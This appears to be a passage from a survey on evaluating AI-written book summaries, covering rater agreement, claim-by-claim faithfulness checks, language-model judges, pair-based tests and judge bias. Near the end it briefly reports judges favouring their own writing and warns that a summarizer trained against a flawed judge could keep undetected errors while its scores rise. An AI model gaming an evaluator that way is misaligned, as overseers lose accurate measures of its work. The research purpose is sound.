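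| Texts | One score for the whole summary | Share of faithful clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, models prevented from copying long phrases | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Judging clauses reduced the spread in every case. The largest reduction, for the stories, is hard to interpret because the whole-summary scores came from an earlier project with a different group of raters. Some of the reduction also comes from averaging many judgments. If a summary has 25 clauses and a rater has a 10% chance of mislabeling each one, the mistakes largely cancel out and move the final score by only about six points.

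Both methods ranked the summarization systems in the same order on average. Clause judgments mainly made the estimates more precise, so researchers could reach the same conclusion with fewer summaries. Judging a random half of the clauses saved work and produced a similar ranking of the summaries, but it increased the spread between raters by 30% to 40%.

The stories averaged about 5,200 words and the papers about 3,100, both far shorter than a novel. Raters could read the whole text shortly before judging, and most said they needed to. Krishna and colleagues tested only faithfulness, and warn that their results may not apply to coherence or to the choice of what to include. Their method gives every clause equal weight, so a mistake about who died counts the same as a mistake about the weather. Agreement therefore improved partly because readers no longer had to judge how much each mistake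 matters.

Agreement also depends heavily on how researchers combine the small judgments. For *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) collected 96 model-written summaries of very short stories from Reddit. Three freelancers labeled each sentence as faithful or unfaithful, with a Fleiss' kappa (a similar measure for more than two raters) of 0.85. Three of the researchers then labeled each summary as a whole, with a kappa of only 0.27. Before discussion, all three agreed on 46% of the summaries.

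The comparison isn't clean, since different people did the two tasks. But a whole-summary label of this kind is fragile, because one unfaithful sentence makes the entire summary unfaithful. The summaries had about six sentences each, so two people who agree on 95% of sentences would agree on all six in only about 74% of summaries. A single slip can change this kind of label, but it has less effect on an average of many small judgments. A rating from 1 to 7 falls somewhere in between, since one mistake may lower it by a point or not at all.

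### Mistakes and differences of interpretation

When two readers disagree, one of them may have made a mistake, or the book may support both answers. Checking more carefully helps only in the first case.

Readers can agree with each other and still miss mistakes. In the study of Reddit stories, the freelancers had a high kappa, and their labels implied that 63.5% of the summaries were faithful. The researchers then added errors they had found themselves and errors found by a third group, who had seen a list of possible errors suggested by GPT-4. The share of faithful summaries fell to 37.5%. The freelancers had identified 35 of the 60 faulty summaries.

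The freelancers accepted one summary that said the main character "dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day". In the story, he invites a woman to dinner in order to kill her and eat her heart. The error is obvious once someone points it out, but they missed it in a story of less than two pages. Readers of a 400-page novel probably miss more. GPT-4's suggestions didn't fully solve the problem, because they also led people to accept suggested errors that weren't real, which the researchers had to remove by hand.

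*Is the Top Still Spinning?* (Subbiah, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same stories, examines differences of interpretation. In one story, a beam of light carries the narrator into the night sky, where he meets strange figures. A model's summary describes this as an alien abduction. Many people accept this as the obvious reading, while others object that the story never mentions aliens, and both views have some merit.

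The researchers sorted ambiguous claims by cause. Most often, the summary used a word that only partly matched the story. Other claims assumed a small detail or skipped a step in a chain of causes. The fewest spelled out something the story's author had deliberately left open, so most of the ambiguity came from careless summarizing rather than from the stories.

All three readers gave the same label to 73% of claims from model-written summaries and 76% of claims from human-written ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. With two possible labels, this means that two readers agreed on about 82% to 84% of claims on average. That is below the 91.3% that Kim and colleagues found, though their readers judged claims that a model had reworded to make sense on their own.

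When a model reworded a set of ambiguous claims to stay closer to the story, the share on which all three people agreed rose from 36% to 57%. If the rewording only removed ambiguity, then ambiguity accounted for about a third of the original disagreements. The rest would come from the people's mistakes in judging, or from ambiguity that the rewording missed. This is a rough estimate from one set of very short stories, but it suggests that neither ambiguity nor mistakes would explain all the disagreement.

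Few claims in book summaries seem to be rejected purely as a matter of opinion. Kim and colleagues classified 7.2% of the reasons for rejecting a claim as subjective. For instance, one reader rejected the statement that a character was torn about confronting his past because the reader thought the character made no real effort to do so, but another reader could reasonably have accepted it. The true share may be higher, since nearly all the books had only one reader, and nobody looked for claims that a second reader would have rejected.

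*Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), a study of meeting summaries, proposes removing ambiguous cases before scoring. It counts a summary as ambiguous if different correct readings lead to different judgments of its faithfulness. Removing these cases would raise agreement and may work well for meetings. With novels, it would tend to remove statements about motives, feelings and themes, which a good summary needs. Rewording such statements seems better than excluding them, at least where the ambiguity comes from the summary.

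Readers agree more easily when the errors are planted. In *LongNovel*, two people compared faithful and faulty versions of a summary side by side, with the source text at hand, and their agreement on which summaries contained errors was 0.902. They had much less to interpret because many of the errors were definite, such as a wrong name or date. The contrast between versions also helped them, and a reader who sees only one summary doesn't have it.

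Rewording and side-by-side comparison do less to help readers agree on coverage, whose scores closely matched the overall scores in the 2021 samples. Readers gave the model's summary of *Dear Edward* a 5 for coverage, although it left out nearly everything about the other passengers. Someone who thinks the passengers are half the point of the novel could defend a 3, and nothing in the text would prove either score wrong.

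## Checking a summary claim by claim with people who know the book

Readers can usually agree on whether a character dies, even when they disagree about how much a missing subplot matters. In *FABLES*, Kim and colleagues therefore split each book summary into single claims and asked someone who knew the book whether each one was true. A summary's faithfulness score is the share of its claims that the reader accepted, so nobody has to rate the whole summary from 1 to 7.

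### From summary to labels

Five off-the-shelf models wrote the summaries by hierarchical merging, a summarization tree in which each merge joins two neighboring summaries. The finished summaries averaged about 600 tokens.

GPT-4 then split every summary into claims of at most two sentences. The researchers told it to write claims that make sense on their own, use names in place of pronouns, and include when, where and why something happened wherever possible. They traced 100 random claims back to the summaries and found nothing added or wrong. In a sample of 20 summaries, the claims left out about 14 of the 371 sentences, nearly all of them empty generalities.

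The splitting sometimes went wrong in other ways. In Mixtral's summary of the fantasy novel *Divine Rivals*, a town prepares for battle against an unknown enemy, Dacre, the god of the Underlings. GPT-4 split this into two claims, one about an unknown enemy and the other just a fragment giving Dacre's name and title.

Readers could mark each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. They explained their choice and added quotations where they could find any. After the last claim, they wrote a general comment on the summary.

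A longer sentence in the same summary mentions that the journalist Roman is under pressure from his father. GPT-4 turned this into a separate claim with his full name: "Roman Kitt is under pressure from his father to join the family business." The reader rejected it, explaining that the father actually bribes people to get Roman his dream job. Someone who didn't know the book would have had little reason to doubt the claim, because fathers in novels often want their sons in the family business.

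A claim can still contain several statements. Another claim from this summary says that Iris wants to be a journalist to uncover the truth about the war, and that the war killed her mother and brother. The reader has to give the whole claim a single label, even if only part of it is wrong.

The share of faithful claims therefore depends on how finely a model splits the summary. Suppose a summary makes 20 statements and three are false. If each statement is a separate claim, 85% of the claims are faithful. If GPT-4 combines the statements into ten pairs, and the false ones end up in different pairs, only 70% of the claims are faithful. GPT-4 did all the splitting in *FABLES*, so its results are roughly comparable with each other but not with those of a study that splits summaries differently. Rewording doubtful claims, as Subbiah and colleagues did, would show which part of a claim needed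 to change.

### How faithful the summaries were

Readers accepted 77% of the 3,158 claims in the 130 summaries, rejected 8%, found 13% partly supported and could not verify 2%. The results varied widely between models:

| Model | Tokens per chunk | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
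| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% | 2.7% |

The models wrote these summaries in February 2024, and all five are long out of date.

The figures for Claude 3 Opus leave out two of the 26 books because the model declined to merge summaries that didn't seem to belong to the same story. For the novel *The Guest*, one of the two summaries to be merged described the text only as a table of contents or similar material. Declining was reasonable, but GPT-4 split the refusal into claims, and a reader judged them. If the two books are included, the share of the model's claims judged faithful falls to 88.9%. Those two books account for only 23 of its 594 claims but 11 of its 23 unfaithful ones.

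Only four of the 130 summaries contained only faithful claims. Two of these were by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and none were by Claude 3 Opus. A model that gets 72% of its claims right would almost never get 23 in a row right if its errors were independent, so errors were probably concentrated in certain books, or some readers were more lenient than others.

Even when nearly all of a model's claims are faithful, many of its summaries contain a mistake. If 98% of claims were faithful and errors were independent, a summary with 24 claims would be free of errors only about 62% of the time.

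The shares of claims rated faithful for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo are less than a percentage point apart, which looks like evidence that the depth of the tree doesn't matter. An average book in the sample has 121,000 tokens. For GPT-4, that makes about 60 chunks of 2,048 tokens, which take six rounds of merging in pairs. For GPT-4 Turbo, with chunks of 100,000 tokens, one merge is enough. If every merge added errors, GPT-4 should have done worse.

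This is weak evidence, however, because the models differ as well as the trees. GPT-4 may have been the more careful summarizer and lost its advantage in the extra merges, or the extra merges may have done no harm. Given the samples, the true difference could also be as large as about five points in either direction. And GPT-4 made fewer claims that were plainly false but more that were only partly right, so the models made different kinds of mistakes even though similar shares of their claims were faithful.

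Ou and Lapata avoided the first problem by using the same Llama 3.1 model with and without a tree. When they checked one novel by hand, 60.0% of claims were correct without a tree, about the same as the 59.1% with plain merging.

### What the false claims were about

Readers marked 247 claims as unfaithful. Kim and colleagues set aside 42 with unclear explanations and sorted the other 205 by subject:

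| Subject of the claim | Share | Example | Reader's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of a character or relationship | 38.6% | Phillip Hardwicke, supposedly dead, turns out to be alive | It is Bella Hardwicke who is alive |
| Event | 31.5% | Patricia confronts June about selling her daughter's manuscript | Patricia never confronts June |
| Cause or effect | 11.2% | Alan becomes a suspect because the murders are so meticulous | He becomes a suspect because he abused Lilly |
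| The book as a whole | 11.2% | The narrative is non-linear and has flashbacks | It is largely linear |
| Thoughts and feelings | 7.5% | Meeting Athena fills Juniper with admiration | Nothing in the book shows that she admires Athena |

For 36.8% of the false claims, readers could give a direct reason, such as that a party took place at Helen's house and not at Victor's. Another 50.2% required indirect reasoning. According to one of these, Alex and Jack bond over shared experiences. The reader replied that they have none, since Jack comes from a wealthy home and Alex's life is nothing like his. No single sentence in the novel states this, so to reject the claim, a reader has to know both characters and be fairly sure that no scene was overlooked.

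Some false claims came from acknowledgments, author biographies and other material outside the story, which the researchers had left in the text. For every model except Claude 3 Opus, this material affected between 19% and 35% of the summaries. GPT-4 Turbo's summary of a fantasy story included a made-up plot about social media, with an Instagram influencer and a TikTok creator, apparently because the book listed its author's accounts.

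Merging summaries in a tree makes this kind of mistake more likely. If the last chunk contains only acknowledgments, it still gets its own summary, and the model then merges that summary with the others as if it covered part of the story. Removing the extra pages first would prevent this, so the error rates partly reflect how the researchers prepared the books.

### Why a quotation often settles nothing

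A reader can prove that an event happened by quoting a single passage, but no passage can prove that Patricia never confronts June. Readers' quotations supported all of their reasoning for only a little over half of the rejected claims. Evidence was often missing because the book contained nothing relevant to quote.

Claims about theme and style are harder to support with specific passages, even when they are true. One reader could tell right away whether a novel dealt with the scars of colonialism but had trouble finding a passage to prove it, because the theme was mostly implicit. Another pointed out that claims about style usually rest on the whole book, so an accurate citation would have to include all of it.

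Quotations can also be unclear on their own. A claim may name a character when the supporting passage says only "she", and identifying her might take several more pages. Outsiders therefore can't recheck many of the labels from the quotations, so they have to trust the reader or read the novel themselves.

### What true claims can leave out

A summary consisting of one true sentence would have a faithful share of 100%. The score measures how much of what the summary says is right, not how much of the story it covers. The readers' general comments provide some evidence on coverage. The table gives the share of summaries that drew each complaint:

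| Complaint | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something important is missing | 52.0% | 80.8% | 65.4% | 84.6% | 65.4% |
| Events are out of order | 33.3% | 36.0% | 46.2% | 50.0% | 61.5% |
| Too much emphasis on minor matters | 20.8% | 34.6% | 19.2% | 30.8% | 46.2% |
| Too little emphasis on something important | 12.5% | 23.1% | 19.2% | 38.5% | 34.6% |
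| Vague or generic statements | 0.0% | 23.1% | 3.9% | 38.5% | 38.5% |

These are probably underestimates, because readers wrote freely and did not have to list every problem.

GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had nearly the same share of faithful claims, but readers complained about omissions in 17 of GPT-4's 26 summaries and 21 of GPT-4 Turbo's 26. They complained more about the order of events in GPT-4's summaries. Neither difference is large for this number of summaries, but a faithfulness score would not have shown either one.

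Missing events were the most common kind of omission, found in 33% to 65% of summaries depending on the model. Missing details about characters and events were the next most common, and up to 23% of a model's summaries left out an important character. One summary of *Divine Rivals* never mentioned the major twist that Roman is Carver, Iris's mysterious pen pal. A reader of another book found that most of GPT-4's claims were true but still wrote, "If I hadn't read the book, I would not understand this summary."

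Vague claims can also inflate the share rated faithful, because a claim that a novel explores love and loyalty is seldom false. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral made vague claims most often and still had the lowest faithful shares, so they were probably further behind on specific, useful claims than the gap in scores suggests.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a claim check that partly addresses this problem. GPT-4 judges whether each claim in a summary of an article is true, then marks the true ones as salient or cosmetic. The score is the number of salient claims divided by the number in a human-written summary. Readers of a novel could make the same distinction with little extra work. A low score would suggest that something was missing, but it wouldn't show what. A summary could also match the human count while making different points.

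### Too much about the ending

Readers said that at least 20% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries put too much emphasis on the end of the book. The figure for GPT-4 Turbo was 7.7%, or two summaries. Both models received the text in very large chunks, often the entire book at once, so Kim and colleagues suspect a problem with processing long inputs. In Claude 3 Opus's summary of *Divine Rivals*, three of the 22 claims come from the god Dacre's storyline at the very end.

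Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Flows*, found the same tendency in newer models. They had nine models summarize 150 novels that are out of copyright, and compared the results with the plot summaries on Wikipedia. Another model matched every sentence of a summary to the chapters it described. On a scale where 0 is the start of the novel and 1 is the end, they then calculated the average position of the matched chapters:

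| Source of the summaries | Average position | Chapters not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.54 | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.57 | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.57 | 24% |
| Qwen 3.5 (9 billion parameters) | 0.54 | 45% |

An average of 0.5 would mean equal attention to both halves. The difference between 0.54 and 0.57 is small, about one chapter in an average-length novel, but it reflects a visible spike at the very end in GPT-5.4's summaries.

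The bias depends on whether the model has the text. When models received only the title and author, the average position was 0.53, compared with 0.56 to 0.57 when they received the whole novel. The bias also tended to increase with model size. Larger models were otherwise closer to Wikipedia in how much of the book they covered, and GPT-5.4 skipped fewer chapters than Wikipedia's editors did.

These figures can't replace readers' comments. The matching model scored only 80 out of 100 on four novels that people had matched by hand. A sentence can also match the right chapter and still be false, and Wikipedia's editors may not give each part of a novel the right emphasis. But the method does show a general pattern that would be hard to see in comments on 26 books.

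### Claim checks of newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the whole *FABLES* procedure, including the human readers, on 2026 models. Current models probably write more faithful summaries than Claude 3 Opus did, but newer studies measure something different or rely on automatic checks.

Besides asking people, Liu and colleagues used four automatic methods that split summaries into claims and check them against outside sources, mainly through web searches. Human-written summaries again scored higher than those by the five models from early 2026, by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 on scales that run up to 1. But only one of the five collections consisted of novels, all of them Chinese, and the researchers acknowledge that search engines may cover Chinese fiction poorly. A true claim about a minor character could fail the check because nobody has written about that character online. So for novels,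 the result is much weaker evidence of faithfulness than a reader's label.

Deng and colleagues give each answer about a section of a novel one score for false statements and another for omissions:

faithfulness = true sentences / all sentences in the answer

recall = key facts in the answer / key facts on the list

They calculate both separately for central themes, supporting ideas and fine details. Models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did worst on fine details, and did worse on questions about deeper meaning than on questions about the plot. A model can't get a good result just by saying very little, because its recall would be low. But each answer responds to a question about one section, so the model doesn't have to select what matters most in the whole book. Readers of the *FABLES* summaries found much missing when models had to do that.

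*LongNovel* goes back to one score for the whole summary, from 0 to 5, and counts anything below 3 as containing false statements. A summary with one or two kinds of planted error gets a 2, and one with three kinds gets a 1. This tests whether a model notices an error, but not whether it can find the false claim. The researchers also kept the eight kinds of error roughly balanced, so the collection can't show which kinds models make most often.

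## Using language models in place of readers

Hiring readers is expensive, and each new set of books requires new readers, so researchers have tried using language models as judges. How well this works depends largely on whether the judge needs to know the book.

### Judging coherence without the book

A person can tell a summary is confusing without reading the book. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write two summaries of each of 100 recent books. They paid four proofreaders to mark every confusing passage and write down the question it raised. One summary mentions "a mysterious man" who introduces the character Proctor to something called Arrivalism, and a proofreader asked who the man was.

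The proofreaders marked 1,193 passages, which the researchers sorted into eight types of error. The most common was mentioning a person, object or place without enough explanation. The other types were missing details about events, missing causes, jumps in time or viewpoint, irrelevant details, repetition, contradictions and unclear language.

GPT-4 then did the proofreaders' job one sentence at a time. For each sentence, it received the whole summary, definitions of the eight types of error, and two other summaries with their errors marked. It either named an error and asked a question about it, or replied that nothing was confusing. A summary's BooookScore is the percentage of its sentences in which GPT-4 found no error. When asked for all the errors in a summary at once, GPT-4 raised too many trivial questions.

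To validate the method, the same four people reviewed marks on summaries they had not worked on. They agreed with 78.2% of GPT-4's marks and 79.7% of the human marks. These figures measure precision, the share of marked errors that are real. Chang and colleagues did not measure recall, the share of real errors that the judge marks, because that would require a complete list of the errors in each summary. A judge that marked only the most obvious errors could have high precision and still miss most of the problems.

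The average scores, however, matched well. For the two kinds of summary, they were 89.4 and 82.1 from people's marks and 90.8 and 82.4 from GPT-4's. GPT-4 was more sensitive to omissions than the proofreaders and less sensitive to repetition and language errors, so the totals agreed better than the individual marks.

### Merging summaries or updating one

The study compared two ways of summarizing a book in chunks. Hierarchical merging builds a summarization tree. In incremental updating, the model keeps one running summary, revises it after each chunk and compresses it when it gets too long. Updating lets the model read each chunk with some knowledge of the story so far, but the model has to decide what to add, drop or rearrange.

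The table gives the BooookScores:

| Model | Tokens per chunk | Merging | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 89.1 | 82.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 84.2 | 67.0 |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 81.5 | 64.5 |
| Claude 2 | 2,048 | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| Claude 2 | 88,000 | 90.3 | 90.9 |

With small chunks, every model wrote more coherent summaries by merging than by revising a running summary. The books averaged 190,000 tokens, or about 93 chunks of 2,048 tokens but only three of 88,000. With the larger chunks, Claude 2 had to revise its summary only a couple of times and did about equally well with both methods, so most of the loss of coherence seems to come from the number of revisions.

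Some proofreaders chose the less coherent summary because it was more informative. When the proofreaders compared 100 pairs of GPT-4 summaries, they preferred the structure of the merged summary in 59% of pairs and that of the updated one in 35%. For level of detail, they chose the updated summary in 83% and the merged one in 11%. Overall, they preferred the merged summary in 54% of pairs and the updated one in 44%, a gap that chance could easily produce.

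BooookScore also doesn't measure whether a summary is true. With large chunks, Claude 2's summary of *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of an Indian family in Uganda, left out the first generation's whole story. Claude 2 also named the wrong woman as one character's mother. A judge given only the summary can't detect either error unless the error makes the text confusing.

### Judging faithfulness with the book

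Kim and colleagues tested model judges on claims that readers had already labeled. They used seven books short enough to fit into the models' context windows and kept only the claims that readers had called faithful or unfaithful. That left 723 claims, 69 of them unfaithful. The judge labeled each claim given either no evidence, the quotations that readers had supplied, five passages that a search program had retrieved from the book, or the entire book.

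They scored the judges by F1, which combines precision and recall. For unfaithful claims, the calculation is:

precision = unfaithful claims flagged / all claims flagged

recall = unfaithful claims flagged / all unfaithful claims

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both precision and recall are high. The F1 for faithful claims works the same way, counting the claims that the judge accepts.

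| Judge | Evidence | F1, faithful claims | F1, unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | None | 0.305 | 0.167 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Readers' quotations | 0.675 | 0.259 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Retrieved passages | 0.779 | 0.249 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Entire book | 0.932 | 0.386 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Entire book | 0.955 | 0.582 |

A judge's F1 on unfaithful claims shows how well it finds mistakes, which is its job. Over 90% of the 723 claims are faithful, so a judge that accepted all of them without reading anything would get an F1 of 0.950 on faithful claims and 0 on unfaithful ones. Claude 3 Opus's high F1 on faithful claims therefore doesn't show that it can find mistakes.

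The two F1 scores imply that Claude 3 Opus caught about 41 of the 69 unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged about 31 faithful ones. GPT-4 Turbo, given the entire book, caught about 28 and wrongly flagged about 48. Readers' quotations helped less than the entire book, probably because they were short and hard to interpret out of context. Of Claude 3 Opus's mistakes, 23% involved claims about something other than the story, such as its structure, 21% involved common-sense reasoning, and 13% came from confusing characters.

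Claude 3 Opus flagged about 72 claims in total, which happens to be close to the true number of 69. A researcher who wanted only the average error rate would have got nearly the right answer, since the missed errors and false alarms canceled out. This depends on how many claims are false to begin with. Suppose that the judge always catches 59% of false claims and wrongly flags 4.7% of true ones, as it did here:

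| Claims that are really false | Claims the judge flags | Flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.7% | 24% |
| 9.5% | 10.0% | 43% |
| 2% | 5.8% | 80% |

The judge underrates good summarizers and overrates bad ones. As summaries improve, a larger share of its flags are false alarms, so a judge that was nearly good enough for the summaries of 2024 could be of little use on better ones unless it improves as fast as the summarizers do.

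Metropolitansky and Larson traced claims down the summarization tree and found that having the whole tree helps. Their method ends the search after a set number of "not supported" verdicts in a row. Lowering that number from three to one raised the share of unsupported claims caught from about 71% to 86.5%, but cut the share of flags that were correct from 75.6% to 44.1%. The better setting depends on whether a person will review the flags. On the same claims, AlignScore, the program Ou and Lapata used to measure agreement with the book, was correct in only 26.8% of its flags, so small differences in its scores are weak evidence of faithfulness.

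### Pairs of nearly identical claims

NoCha is a test made up of the 1,001 pairs of statements that Karpinska and colleagues bought from readers. It covers 67 books, 63 of them published in 2023 or 2024. Each pair has one true and one false statement, which differ in a single respect. In NoCha's example, about the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*, the statements differ on whether a character called Nusis can work out what kind of portal a certain key opens. She cannot, because the key is really the cure for a poison.

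The model judges each claim in a pair without seeing the other, and the pair counts only if both labels are right. A model that calls everything true would get half the labels right but none of the pairs, and random guessing would get 25% of the pairs.

The second readers' four disagreements over 152 claims put human accuracy at 97.4%. If those claims formed 76 complete pairs, the readers got at least 72 of the pairs right, or about 95%. The commercial models of mid-2024 did far worse:

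| Model | Pairs right | True claims accepted | False claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 77.5% | 75.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49.4% | 82.2% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.1% | 59.7% | 83.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.0% | 55.3% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.2% | 57.2% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.2% | 51.7% | 78.1% |

No model with downloadable weights did better than guessing. The last two columns show that Claude 3 Opus tended to accept claims and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to reject them, so the two could give the same summary very different faithfulness scores even if they understood the book equally well.

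Karpinska and colleagues had readers sort 121 of the pairs by how much of the book a person must read to check them. One or two sentences were enough for 12% of these pairs, and a longer passage was enough for 40%. The other 48% required the whole book. The commercial models got 59.8% of the pairs right when one or two sentences were enough, 47.6% when a longer passage was enough, and 41.6% when the whole book was required. On four collections of short stories, Claude 3 Opus did up to 44.5 percentage points worse when given the whole collection than when given only the story that the claim was about.

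The models sometimes labeled a claim correctly but gave a faulty explanation. Three of the researchers checked the models' explanations for seven books they had read. Among correctly labeled claims, 17% of Claude 3 Opus's explanations contained errors, as did 22% of GPT-4o's and 66% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's. In one case GPT-4o rightly rejected a claim about the thriller *Safe and Sound*, but supported its answer with a line that does not appear in the novel. Someone checking a model judge's explanations would therefore need the book too.

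All of these scores are out of date. By early 2025, the best result was 67.4%, by OpenAI's o1-preview. According to NoCha's *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*, the team added 164 pairs from 13 more books in November 2024 and promised to keep testing new models. The models of 2026 very probably do better than o1-preview, which is two years old, but we can't tell from its score how much better.

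### Training a model to check claims

In *CLIPPER*, Pham, Chang and Iyyer (2025) tried to improve small models at this task by training them on claims written by other models. They first asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write pairs of true and false claims from the full text of a book. Only 27% of the claims they checked had no faults. Many were duplicates or cited the wrong chapters.

Shortening the books first produced better claims. Claude outlined each chapter and GPT-4o summarized the whole book, reducing an average of 90,000 tokens to an outline of about 8,700 and a summary of about 600. Claude then wrote the claims from the outline and summary, along with the reasoning for each answer. This raised the share of claims without faults to 83% and cut the cost to five cents a claim, compared with about $1.70 for one written by a reader.

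The result was a set of 19,000 claims about 479 old books. After training on it, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters got 76.0% of pairs right on new claims of the same kind, up from 27.9%. On NoCha, its score rose only from 16.5% to 32.2%.

Pham and colleagues think the gap arises because readers ask about small details that an outline leaves out. A summarization tree loses information in the same way, and here the loss carries over into the training data. A model trained on these claims learns to check the kinds of details that another model included in its outlines. GPT-4o also checked the claims against the outlines rather than the books, so a mistake in an outline could be accepted as true. People checked 66 of the finished claims against the books and found six invalid.

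Models trained on claims about single chapters did better than models trained on claims that connect several chapters, even when the test claims connected several chapters. The researchers attributed this to the size of the models. The trained models were also worse at rejecting false claims than at recognizing true ones, which is a weakness in a judge meant to find errors. One of them misjudged 97 false claims but only 37 true ones.

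### Judges of 2025 and 2026

Newer models are very good at checking a statement once they have the right part of the book. *Narrative World Model* (2026) tested systems that search long fiction for evidence a model can use to answer questions. Given the correct chapter, Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 176 questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 175. With evidence from the best search system, they got 90% and 84%, and with evidence from an ordinary one, both got 18%. Finding the evidence is now much harder than interpreting it, at least for questions that have a correct chapter. Claims about a theme, or about something that never happens, have no such chapter, so this result may not apply to them.

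Language models still have difficulty telling true claims from similar false ones. In *SciTrue* (2026), which deals with scientific claims, GPT-5.5 reached an F1 of 84.5 out of 100 on single claims but got both claims right in only 69.9% of pairs. A combination of models scored 73.0% on pairs, and 93.5% when it could use the fact that the claims came in pairs. Comparing two versions of a claim is much easier than judging one alone, but someone checking a real summary has only one version.

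On short texts, model judges can do as well as hired annotators or better. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared both with an expert's labels on 522 summaries of support conversations. A judge based on GPT-4o matched the expert more closely than the annotators did on almost every measure, and was about 15 times faster. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) found that even small models rank systems much as people do when they score short answers against a reference answer.

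Other results are less reassuring, even for texts of a page or two. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), the best judge had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on faithful and unfaithful texts) of 84%. Claude 3 Opus, given the entire book, scored about 77% by the same measure on Kim and colleagues' claims. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), the best judge disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection, which is more than the share of false claims in many summaries.

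Model judges also disagree. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four of them compared summaries of 200 articles. Their kappas for individual comparisons ranged from 0.29 to 0.52, but they ranked the summarizers in a similar order overall. As with BooookScore, averages were more reliable than single judgments.

A language model can agree with people on most judgments and still miss the rare answers. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), which is not about summaries, compared GPT-5 with people on 130 judgments. They agreed on 94%, but people had answered something other than "yes" in eight cases, and GPT-5 recognized only one of those. Eight cases are too few to measure the failure rate.

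Many standard tests of claim checking would not reveal this weakness either. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) found that most claims in nine collections can be checked by finding a direct statement in the text. Half of the false claims in *FABLES* required indirect reasoning.

Model judges are therefore good enough to replace people for scoring coherence, and probably for ranking summarizers that differ widely in faithfulness. There is no good evidence yet that they can replace readers for deciding whether a particular claim about a new novel is true. Nobody seems to have tested 2026 models against readers' labels on whole-book summaries like those in *FABLES* and published the results, and these models could well do better than the older results suggest.

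In the meantime, a model judge can reduce a reader's work without replacing the reader. At five and a half minutes a claim, a reader would take about 66 hours to check all 723 claims, but under seven to check only the 72 that Claude 3 Opus flagged. About 28 false claims would remain among the 651 it accepted, however, and the reader would have to check a random sample of those 651 to estimate how many it had missed.

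### When similar models write and judge

Using the same model to write and judge summaries creates another problem, because the model may favor its own writing. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, the judge was either the model that had written the summaries or a second model. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2 rated their own summaries too highly compared with those by people and other models. It also found that the better a model could recognize its own writing, the more it favored that writing.

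This bias isn't universal. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored its own summaries higher than other judges did, but Llama 3.1 70B scored its own lower. GPT-4, as the judge in BooookScore, rated merged summaries by Claude 2 above its own. Liu and colleagues used five models from early 2026 as judges, and all five agreed with the human raters in preferring human-written summaries to model-written ones for informativeness and faithfulness.

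Researchers can test for favoritism by repeating the evaluation with a model from another company. *Narrative World Model* did this because Claude Opus 4.8 had helped settle the correct answers and had also answered the questions. When Gemini 3.1 Pro answered instead, most scores fell by several points, but the best systems stayed in the same order.

Using a second company's model as the judge doesn't solve the problem of shared mistakes. If the writer and the judge both assume that a father wants his son in the family business, the judge will miss the false claim about Roman Kitt, even if neither model prefers its own work. Models trained on much of the same text may well make many of the same assumptions. Adding judges helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ. In *SciTrue*, combining three strong models gave 72.2% of pairs, but combining all eight gave 66.2%, because the weaker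 models added mistakes.

The problem gets worse if the judge supplies the training signal, a use that Kim and colleagues suggest for better judges. If the judge misses four in ten false claims, the summarizer gets the same reward for those claims as for true ones. Training would remove the errors the judge detects and leave the rest, but the judge's scores would rise regardless. Only someone who had read the book could tell how much the summaries had actually improved.

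## How NarrativeQA questions were written from plot summaries, and how answers are scored

A question with a known answer is easier to score than a summary, because the answer is written before any model is tested and nobody has to decide afterwards how much a missing subplot matters. But whoever writes the answer has to know the story, which for a novel normally means many hours of reading. Kočiský and colleagues avoided this reading for NarrativeQA, the first large set of questions about whole books and film scripts, by showing the people who wrote the questions and answers only a plot summary from Wikipedia.

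### Writing questions without the book

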